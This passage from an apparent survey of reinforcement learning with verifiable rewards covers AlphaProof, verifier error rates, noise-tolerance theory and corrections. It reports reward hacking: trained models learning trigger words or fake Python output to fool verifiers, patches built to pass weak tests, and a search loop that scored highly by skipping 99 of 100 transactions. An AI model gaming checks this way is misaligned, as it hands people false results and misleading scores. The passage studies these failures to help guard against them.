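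The team first trained the network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations could be wrong without doing much harm, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement as written, and Lean could check the result just as well for a mistranslated problem. The reinforcement learning phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

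For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while solving them. If every attempt at a theorem fails, it has no success to learn from, so a language model generates variants of the theorem, such as special cases and generalisations. AlphaProof trains on these and then returns to the original. The table gives the share of problems solved with different amounts of computing per problem.

| Method and computing per problem | High-school contests (miniF2F) | Past IMO problems without geometry | Putnam (university contest) |
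|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The table doesn't show how much of the later gain came from training, because computing also rose a thousandfold, from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days. On the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 360 times as much search added 10.5 percentage points. At the same rate per tenfold increase, a thousand times as much search would have added about 12 points, compared with 14.6 from training on variants. The gains from search may well have slowed before then, and Hubert and colleagues report that training on variants often solves problems that more search doesn't.

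At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Together with a geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. But AlphaProof took two to three days of training per problem, and people had to translate the problems into Lean. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, another model suggested hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

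Other systems have since achieved stronger results. *Aristotle* (2025) reports a gold-medal-level result on the 2025 IMO with proofs in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. These systems combine trained models with search and informal reasoning in different ways, so their scores don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

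### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model that answers more questions correctly after RLVR may have gained a new ability or only become more likely to use one it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their trained versions up to 1,024 tries per problem. The problems covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

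The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them on all the benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries per problem. In one training run, the share of training questions solved on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

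Training can raise a model's success rate with one try while lowering it with many. Suppose a base model solves problem A 50% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training raises A to 95% but lowers B to 0.1%. The average success rate with one try rises from 26% to about 48%. With 256 tries, the base model solves both problems almost every time, but the trained model solves B only 23% of the time. GRPO does little to prevent the drop on B, because with eight answers per group, 85% of the base model's groups on B contain no correct answer to reinforce. Updates from problems like A can also make the approach that B needs less likely.

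Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were just guessing. They read the base model's answers to 25 hard GSM8K questions that it had solved at least once, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned a high probability to solutions written by the trained model, so it could plausibly have produced them itself.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning fine-tuned on the stronger model's reasoning, did better than its base model at every number of tries. DeepSeek-R1's answers included solutions that the smaller model rarely or never produced, whereas a verifier can only select among the model's own attempts.

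The trained models in this study were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (2025) by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, regularly updating the reference model that limits how far training can drift. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the base model failed at every attempt. The improvement was largest where the base model had been weak. On some mathematics benchmarks, the trained model's advantage shrank or disappeared when both models were given many tries.

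*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, here with a curriculum that orders problems by difficulty. The GRPO formula gives one reason this could work. If $p$ is 0.1% on a hard problem, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a success. If the model first trains on easier problems and this raises $p$ to 5%, 56% of groups contain one.

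AlphaProof's training suggests the same. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of tree search, and earlier versions could not match this even with vastly more search. This is compatible with the results from Yue and colleagues, because AlphaProof trained on far more problems than the models they tested and learned to find proofs step by step. Long training on varied problems can probably do more than short training on a narrow set of questions, which seems mostly to make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

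Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, it will usually fail in 256 tries. A trained model that solves it half the time has a new ability in practice, even though the base model could have found the same solution. The best choice of generator also depends on the number of tries. The trained model is better for someone who needs one reliable answer, but a discovery run that draws thousands of candidates and has a good verifier may do better with a model that has kept more variety in its outputs.

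### Improvement under random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, gained about 21 percentage points on 500 MATH problems after training with random rewards, even though such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. With rewards for correct answers, it gained about 29 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

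The researchers think training strengthened a habit the Qwen model already had. Before training, about 65% of its answers included Python code, which it wrote as part of its reasoning but did not run. After training, more than 90% did. Random rewards alone would raise and lower the probability of common and rare behaviour about equally, but GRPO's clipping rule limits some of these changes in a way that favours what the model already does often. This helped the Qwen model because, even before training, its answers with code were correct more often than those without.

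The random-reward result supports the view that some RLVR gains come from existing abilities. So does an experiment cited in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), in which training on a single mathematics problem improved a model's results on other problems from the same collection, even though one problem can't contain much new mathematics. Correct rewards still produced larger gains than random ones, so they are useful, and the random-reward result can't explain AlphaProof's improvement over 80,000 TPU-days. But it does mean that a gain in one family of models is weak evidence for a new training method, unless the researchers also compare it with random rewards. Many of the models that Yue and colleagues studied were also Qwen models.

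### Training on one unsolved problem

The training described so far aims to produce a model that does well on many questions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead train a model on the one problem they want to solve. With their method, TTT-Discover (TTT stands for test-time training), the model has to find only one excellent solution, and it is no longer needed after that.

Like AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover builds on earlier solutions. It favors high-scoring ones but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and it rates each by the best solution derived from it rather than the average. Unlike AlphaEvolve, it also updates the model's weights after every 512 answers. A run has 50 such rounds, or 25,600 answers in total.

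The update has to favour exceptional answers, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward and can settle on safe, mediocre ones. TTT-Discover instead gives each answer an advantage of

$$\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\operatorname{mean}(e^{\beta R})} - 1,$$

where $R$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ controls how strongly the best answers dominate. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the average gives advantages of −1, 0 and 1, so training leaves the middle answer alone. With $\beta = 2$, the advantages are −0.95, −0.65 and 1.60, so training makes the middle answer less likely and concentrates on the best one. The software adjusts $\beta$ during the run, and a further penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

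The team used the open model gpt-oss-120b and compared TTT-Discover with 25,600 independent answers from the same model.

| Problem (better direction) | Best earlier result | Independent answers | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
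| TriMul code on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder fishing contest (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder production planning (higher) | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data, PBMC data set (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TriMul is a calculation in AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. TTT-Discover set records on six of the seven problems, but its margins in the AtCoder contests were tiny. In the fishing contest, it started from a program that would already have placed fifth. It did not beat human programmers on another piece of chip code, and it only matched the best known packing of 26 circles. On the Erdős problem, answers generated independently, without training or reuse of earlier solutions, already beat AlphaEvolve's result and accounted for more than a third of the improvement on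 that record.

A test on TriMul separates the effect of training from the effect of building on earlier programs. The figures are the best code's running times in microseconds.

| | Weights fixed | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch each time | 5,352 | 5,274 |
| Build on earlier programs | 2,061 | 1,203 |

Training barely helped unless it was combined with reusing earlier programs and used the right objective. Training on the average reward while reusing programs gave 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than no training. This is strong evidence that the combination matters on this problem, but it comes from one task, and the team acknowledges that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

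A run cost about $500 in total, or two cents per answer. Bhan and colleagues paid less than a tenth of that total for each of their grids with fixed weights, but they generated a few hundred candidates and worked on different problems, so the prices don't show which method is more efficient.

Much of the cost of test-time training comes from updating a large model. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this cost by training only a small model that suggests what to change, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the code. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, training the 8-billion-parameter small model cost about 58% less than training the 120-billion-parameter code-writing model, and the scores were almost the same, 83.19 against 83.72. With a stronger code-writing model, the score rose to 91.89, above the best human result of 89.10. Part of that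 rise comes from the stronger code-writing model, so it doesn't measure how much training the small model helped.

Changing the weights may not be necessary. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a method that keeps the weights fixed and develops an external memory during the search. It did better than test-time training and ordinary search on five tasks with three models. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it needed 83% to 85% fewer calculations than TTT-Discover and took about half the time, not counting the time for testing candidates. If other teams confirm this, the lesson from TTT-Discover would be that a search should learn from its attempts, and storing what it learns in a well-kept memory could take less computation than changing the weights.

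All these methods need a score that shows partial progress. TTT-Discover works only with continuous rewards, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the most important next step is to handle problems where rewards are rare or pass-or-fail. Training on variants of a problem, as AlphaProof does, is one way to do this.

### Carry-over to tasks without a verifier

The case for RLVR would be much stronger if training on mathematics and code also improved work that no program can check. DeepSeek provided some evidence by testing its model after each stage of training. It first trained the model on only the readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks (the second column of figures). Next, it fine-tuned the model on accepted answers and general text, and finally it used rewards for both reasoning and human preferences.

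| Benchmark | Readable examples | Reasoning RL | Fine-tuning on mixed data | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

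When DeepSeek trained its model with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the model's scores on mathematics and MMLU-Pro rose by 10 to 15 points. Its instruction-following score barely changed. Its score rose on one of the two benchmarks that measure which answers people would prefer, and fell on the other. Both preference scores rose sharply in the final stage, when DeepSeek added reward models trained on preferences. So the gains from training on reasoning tasks carried over to other questions with definite answers, but much less to tasks where quality is a matter of judgment.

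Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little in other fields. But when the team trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone using two different methods, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other fields, while fine-tuning on written solutions often damaged general abilities. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already tends to give, whereas fine-tuning on someone else's solutions pulls it further from its earlier behaviour.

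These results conflict less than they seem to, because many tests of other fields still use questions with a correct answer. We can learn little from such tests about whether a model trained on proofs writes better essays or gives better advice. For tasks like these, DeepSeek relied on human-written examples and preference rewards. It used the rewards in only the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

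## Experiments with verifiers that make mistakes

Training makes accepted answers more likely whether or not they are correct, so a verifier's mistakes can end up in the model. Answer checkers, unit tests and model judges all make mistakes, and even a perfect proof checker can certify a proof of the wrong statement. Some of these mistakes only slow training, while others ruin the model.

### How often verifiers are wrong

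Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A plain text comparison, for example, treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of all correct answers. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65%. Another team rechecked 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct, mostly with differences in language, format or notation. (This is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't comparable with the 7% to 14%.)

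How a checker is set up greatly affects how often it makes mistakes. In an audit also cited in the survey, Xin tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were provably equal to the reference. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Xin also found false positives in one checker, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A tolerance relative to the size of the number would explain this, since an error of 1 in 10,000 is only 0.01%.

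The answer key can also be wrong. Zhu and Kang built a deliberately faulty key from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of those answers were correct.

Unit tests mostly err in the other direction, by accepting wrong code. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, an automated attacker tried to write patches that were wrong but passed the tests. It succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and on 18.4% at the first attempt. These figures count tasks whose tests have an exploitable gap, so an ordinary wrong patch, written without looking for one, would pass less often.

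Language models acting as judges tend to accept too much, though not always. The survey gives these rates for three verifiers:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (a reward model), calibration questions | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Judges also accept answers with no content. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted single symbols, such as a colon, and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. Judges often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. One study estimated that a panel of nine frontier models was worth about two independent votes.

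With a proof checker such as Lean, the errors lie in the formal statements. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a valid proof doesn't show that the intended problem was solved. An audit of five collections of formal problems reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. In a system that translated answers into Lean before trying to prove them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct, and the rest were wrong despite the proof.

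### Resampling against weak tests

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues measured how gaps in unit tests affect a loop that generates programs until one passes. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. For each model, they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They ran the larger test suites on the programs that passed the original tests.

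The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the larger suites. This held for models from several families, including Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command and GPT-4o. The arithmetic described earlier explains part of this link, because correct programs are rarer among a weak model's candidates. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

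The harm from wrong programs that pass also limits the useful number of tries. The best number was often below 10, and for a weak model it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones, because they followed instructions on naming, comments and line length less well.

Stroebl and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they treated the larger test suites as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that another researcher inspected MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and found that only about half were wrong. The study may therefore overstate the gap on MBPP+. The SWE-bench Verified attack shows that tests for realistic software also have weaknesses.

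Stroebl and colleagues left open whether tests written by language models would change their results. In the SWE-bench Verified study, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to close such gaps were defective and rejected the reference solution, replacing false positives with false negatives. Verifiers can also miss more mistakes when the generator is stronger. One verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing.

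### How errors scale the learning signal

A false positive spoils one result in resampling, whereas in training each false positive or false negative changes the model slightly. As before, let $p$ be the share of correct answers, $\alpha$ the false-positive rate and $\beta$ the false-negative rate. Suppose the errors are random, so that an answer's chance of being accepted depends only on whether it is correct.

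A correct answer then earns an average reward of $1-\beta$, and a wrong one earns $\alpha$. The mean reward over all answers is $p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha$. GRPO subtracts this mean from each reward, which leaves on average

$$(1-p)(1-\alpha-\beta) \;\text{ for a correct answer}, \qquad -p\,(1-\alpha-\beta) \;\text{ for a wrong one}.$$

With a perfect verifier, these would be $1-p$ and $-p$. Random errors therefore multiply both by the same factor,

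$$J = 1-\alpha-\beta,$$

known in statistics as Youden's index. The rule-based checker in the table above has $J$ = 0.90 and the judge on the same problems has $J$ = 0.50. A verifier that tosses a coin has $J$ = 0, and so does one that accepts everything. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers earn more than correct ones.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, which changes with the error rates too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine both effects in an equation for how $p$ changes on a single problem during training. In its simplest form, with learning rate $\eta$, it is

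$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^2.$$

When $J$ is positive, $p$ rises towards 1 and the model learns. When $J$ is zero, $p$ drifts in no particular direction, and when $J$ is negative, $p$ falls towards 0. As long as $J$ stays positive, noise would affect only how fast the model learns and not its final accuracy, unless training includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. With that penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller $J$ means a lower final accuracy.

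To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the test results with fixed probabilities. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems with one try each.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
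| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of $J$ mattered as predicted. Even a slightly negative value destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. But the runs with a positive $J$ ended at different accuracies after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up. Rad and colleagues leave this question open.

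At $J$ = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say their theory supports this, but the late-stage result they cite suggests the opposite. In that result, the error rate shrinks like $1/t^2$ without false negatives but only like $1/t$ with them.

Their equation does explain the result early in training. With no false positives, few answers pass while correct ones are rare, so $\sigma$ is small and each pass carries more weight. At 12.8% accuracy, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. (These values assume large groups. With the eight answers per group that the team used, the advantage is about 1.25 to 1.)

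### How much random error training tolerates

Several studies have tried to measure how much verifier error training can tolerate, and their results seem to contradict each other. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks. Each time a task came up, there was a fixed probability that they would flip the test results of all its answers. The average score on validation tasks stayed within one percentage point of the score from error-free training at flip rates up to 20%, and was two points below it at 30%.

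The title overstates the strength of the evidence, though. There were only 90 validation tasks, and at a flip rate of 20% the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at flip rates of 40% and above.

The table sets this result beside others. Gupta and Joshi supply the figures for all the studies except the one by Plesner and colleagues.

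| Study | Model and task | Errors | Loss against clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, short Python tasks | All answers to 30% of questions, redrawn each time | 2.0 points |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | All answers to 40% of questions | 3.8 points |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | All answers to 30% of questions | Collapse |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Several models | Individual answers at random | 0.2 to 30.7 points |
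| Zhu and Kang | Five mathematics benchmarks | The model's own wrong answers in 10% to 100% of the answer key | 1.5 to 9.8 points |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the type of noise. Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage in it, so at a flip rate $f$ the average advantage is $(1-2f)$ times the correct one. It therefore keeps the correct sign for $f$ below 50%. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards are still equal after flipping, and the model learns nothing from that group.

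Flipping answers individually can do more harm than flipping whole groups. In a group of eight wrong answers, a 10% flip rate has a 57% chance of producing at least one false positive. If there is exactly one, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, which pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer. In the runs by Plesner and colleagues, individual flips at 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while whole-group flips lowered it only to 0.891. Most of these comparisons use one or two runs per setting, but both models tested with both kinds of flip showed the same pattern.

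The wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang used introduce another kind of error. Each error repeats whenever its question comes up, so it doesn't average out, and it rewards a mistake that the model already tends to make. A model can learn such errors, at least for individual questions. In this study, the trained model also did worse than its base version when both had more than one try per problem.

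Training settings also affect accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes, with a penalty for drifting from the original model and without GRPO's usual clipping. Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that such a penalty lowers final accuracy. In a short test, restoring the clipping recovered about six points.

The effect of verifier errors also depends on the model, which $J$ doesn't account for. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. It is therefore risky to generalise from Qwen models, which 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used. Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, but that doesn't fully explain Qwen2.5-7B's tolerance of errors in the study by Lv and colleagues, because the model stopped learning when they flipped half of the questions.

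Real verifiers don't make random errors. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best validation score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the validation score reached 0.704 early on and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct outputs, but the small one accepted more wrong ones. The team did only one training run with each judge and didn't identify how training exploited the small judge, if it did.

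### Errors a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested such exploitation directly by building faults into an otherwise perfect verifier. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check these answers exactly, so the team could track each model's true accuracy along with the rewards it received. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

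Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly just delayed learning, as did false negatives that depended on the form of the answer. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that fooled the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but with a delay.

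False positives that followed a pattern were much more harmful. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one, nearly every answer passed by about step 50 and progress stalled. The verifier also accepted, in separate runs, every answer that contained a particular word. With "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. With "python", it ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a perfect verifier. (Gupta and Joshi give these figures.)

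The model learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by a made-up result, rather than just adding the word "python" to a normal solution. Nothing executed the code. For the sum above, the model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. "Certainly" usually came before ordinary step-by-step arithmetic, so a model that learned to use that word could still calculate.

A rare error of this kind can matter more than a frequent random one. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and 5% of both the correct and the incorrect answers contain the trigger word. The verifier's false-positive rate is then 5%, and $J$ is 0.95. But an answer with the word always gets a reward of 1, while one without it gets 0.2 on average. Training therefore makes the word more common, which pushes the false-positive rate towards 100% and $J$ towards zero. Once every answer contains the word, all the rewards are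 equal and the model stops learning, however inaccurate it has become.

Random false positives at a rate of 50% give a $J$ of only 0.5, but the model can't make them more likely by changing its wording, so only correctness raises the expected reward. When the model can trigger a fault in the verifier, training changes the error rate, and a rate measured beforehand is only the starting value.

Egashira and colleagues measure how harmful a trigger $t$ is by its *conditional advantage*,

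$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. If $C(t)$ is negative, answers with the trigger are worse than average. To test the measure, the team repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative $C(t)$ led to collapse, while common ones with a positive $C(t)$ led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative $C(t)$ tended to disappear during training and did little damage.

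In another test, the initial error rate again predicted training results poorly. When the team made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, halving the accepted range, training went worse than with the full range. The stricter verifier had fewer false positives at the start, but it seems to have pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

This experiment used one simple task, small models and artificial faults, but Gupta and Joshi found similar results with natural verifiers. In one study, a language model served as the judge, and 94% of the trained model's outputs were eventually only the phrase "Thought Process:". Faults that the model can't easily trigger do less harm. Leaky tests for MBPP raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems. The false positives didn't become more common over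 800 steps.

### Correcting for noise

If someone knows a verifier's error rates, they can try to undo the errors statistically. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing this. The backward correction replaces each observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

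With $\alpha$ = 10% and $\beta$ = 20%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its reward averages 1, and a wrong answer's averages 0, as with a perfect verifier. But the formula divides by $J$, so it greatly magnifies chance variation when $J$ is small.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\beta$. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\beta$ and rejected answers a weight of $\beta-1$. These weights average zero for correct answers and $-J$ for wrong ones, so the model learns by moving away from wrong answers, which is the right direction on average.

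Both corrections have to bypass GRPO's usual scaling, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would cancel them. When the verifier's errors are purely random, the average update already points in the right direction, so Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

Cai and colleagues first tested the corrections on random errors with the rates in the example. On six mathematics benchmarks, both corrections came close to the results of training without those errors. They then gave the algorithms the wrong error rates. The backward correction performed worse when the assumed rates were too high, while the forward one hardly changed.

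In a harder test, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false-positive rate of 20% throughout. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved an average of 20.3% of the problems before training and 17.6% after uncorrected training. It solved 31.2% after training with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. The fall without correction seems inconsistent with the theory, because $J$ was positive for every format (0.75 or 0.35). One possible reason is that the errors were fixed, so the same answer to the same question always got the same wrong verdict.

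The corrections helped less with the natural errors of a rule-based checker. Here Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. For example, if the checker accepts 200 answers and rejects 800, and the second model overturns 8 of 80 sampled rejections, then probably about 80 of the 800 rejections are false negatives. The estimated rate is then 80 out of 280 correct answers, or 29%. This assumes that the checker has no false positives and that the second model is right.

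| Average solved with one try | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Model as judge | Second opinions only | Second opinions and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

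The forward correction improved results by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. With eight tries per problem, the advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama. Using a language model as the judge gave worse results than the rule-based checker for all four models and left Llama less accurate than before training.

Neither correction is known to work against a fault that the model can learn to trigger. Both assume that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, and Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains when the features that cause those errors also affect what the model writes. They recommend combining the corrections with a better verifier then. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction also failed on the wrong answer keys built by Zhu and Kang, even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the answers helped.

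Egashira and colleagues tried occasional access to a perfect verifier instead. When they used it at every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases, the model kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. On a real task, a perfect verifier may be too expensive to use that often, or may not exist.

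Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen without it. But when the researchers searched for new tricks, the ones they found still fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

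## Cases in which the loop satisfied the test and not the task

Researchers planted many of the faults in those experiments, so they knew what to look for. In ordinary use, people often notice a fault only when a score looks too good to be true, and by then the loop may have been building on false results for some time.

### A schedule that left out 99 of 100 transactions

The 40-run comparison by Oved and colleagues contains a clear example. In one of its tasks, a candidate program receives 100 database transactions and returns an order in which to run them. The goal is a short makespan, the time from the start until the last transaction finishes, and the score is

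$$\frac{10^6}{1+\text{makespan}}.$$

Before scoring a schedule, the verifier checks that it is valid. If the program returns the transaction numbers $s_1,\dots,s_m$, the verifier makes sure that no transaction appears twice, so $s_i \ne s_j$ whenever $i \ne j$. It should also have required

$$m = 100,$$

because 100 different numbers between 1 and 100 must include every transaction. Without this condition, a list with one transaction is a valid schedule, and it finishes very quickly.

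The table shows the best program that each method found in 40 runs, with results for three workloads of 100 transactions each.

| Method | Score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program ran one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. Its score was about four times any earlier result, which is hard to miss. OpenEvolve's program is arguably more worrying because its score could pass for ordinary progress. It completed two workloads, dropped about 45 transactions from the third, and scored only 13% above EvoX's program.

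Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme shortcut. If someone had done $k$ of these runs, chosen at random, the chance of seeing it at least once would have been

$$1-\frac{(40-k)(39-k)}{40\cdot 39}.$$

The chance that at least one run finds the shortcut is 5% for one run, 15% for three and 44% for ten. If any run finds it, that run gets the top score, because no complete schedule scores nearly as high. Longer runs would have made little difference, since AdaEvolve's results on this task peaked after 40 of the 200 rounds.

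The fault also distorted the averages. AdaEvolve had the highest average score per run, 4,766, against 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. But if both extreme runs scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put it last.

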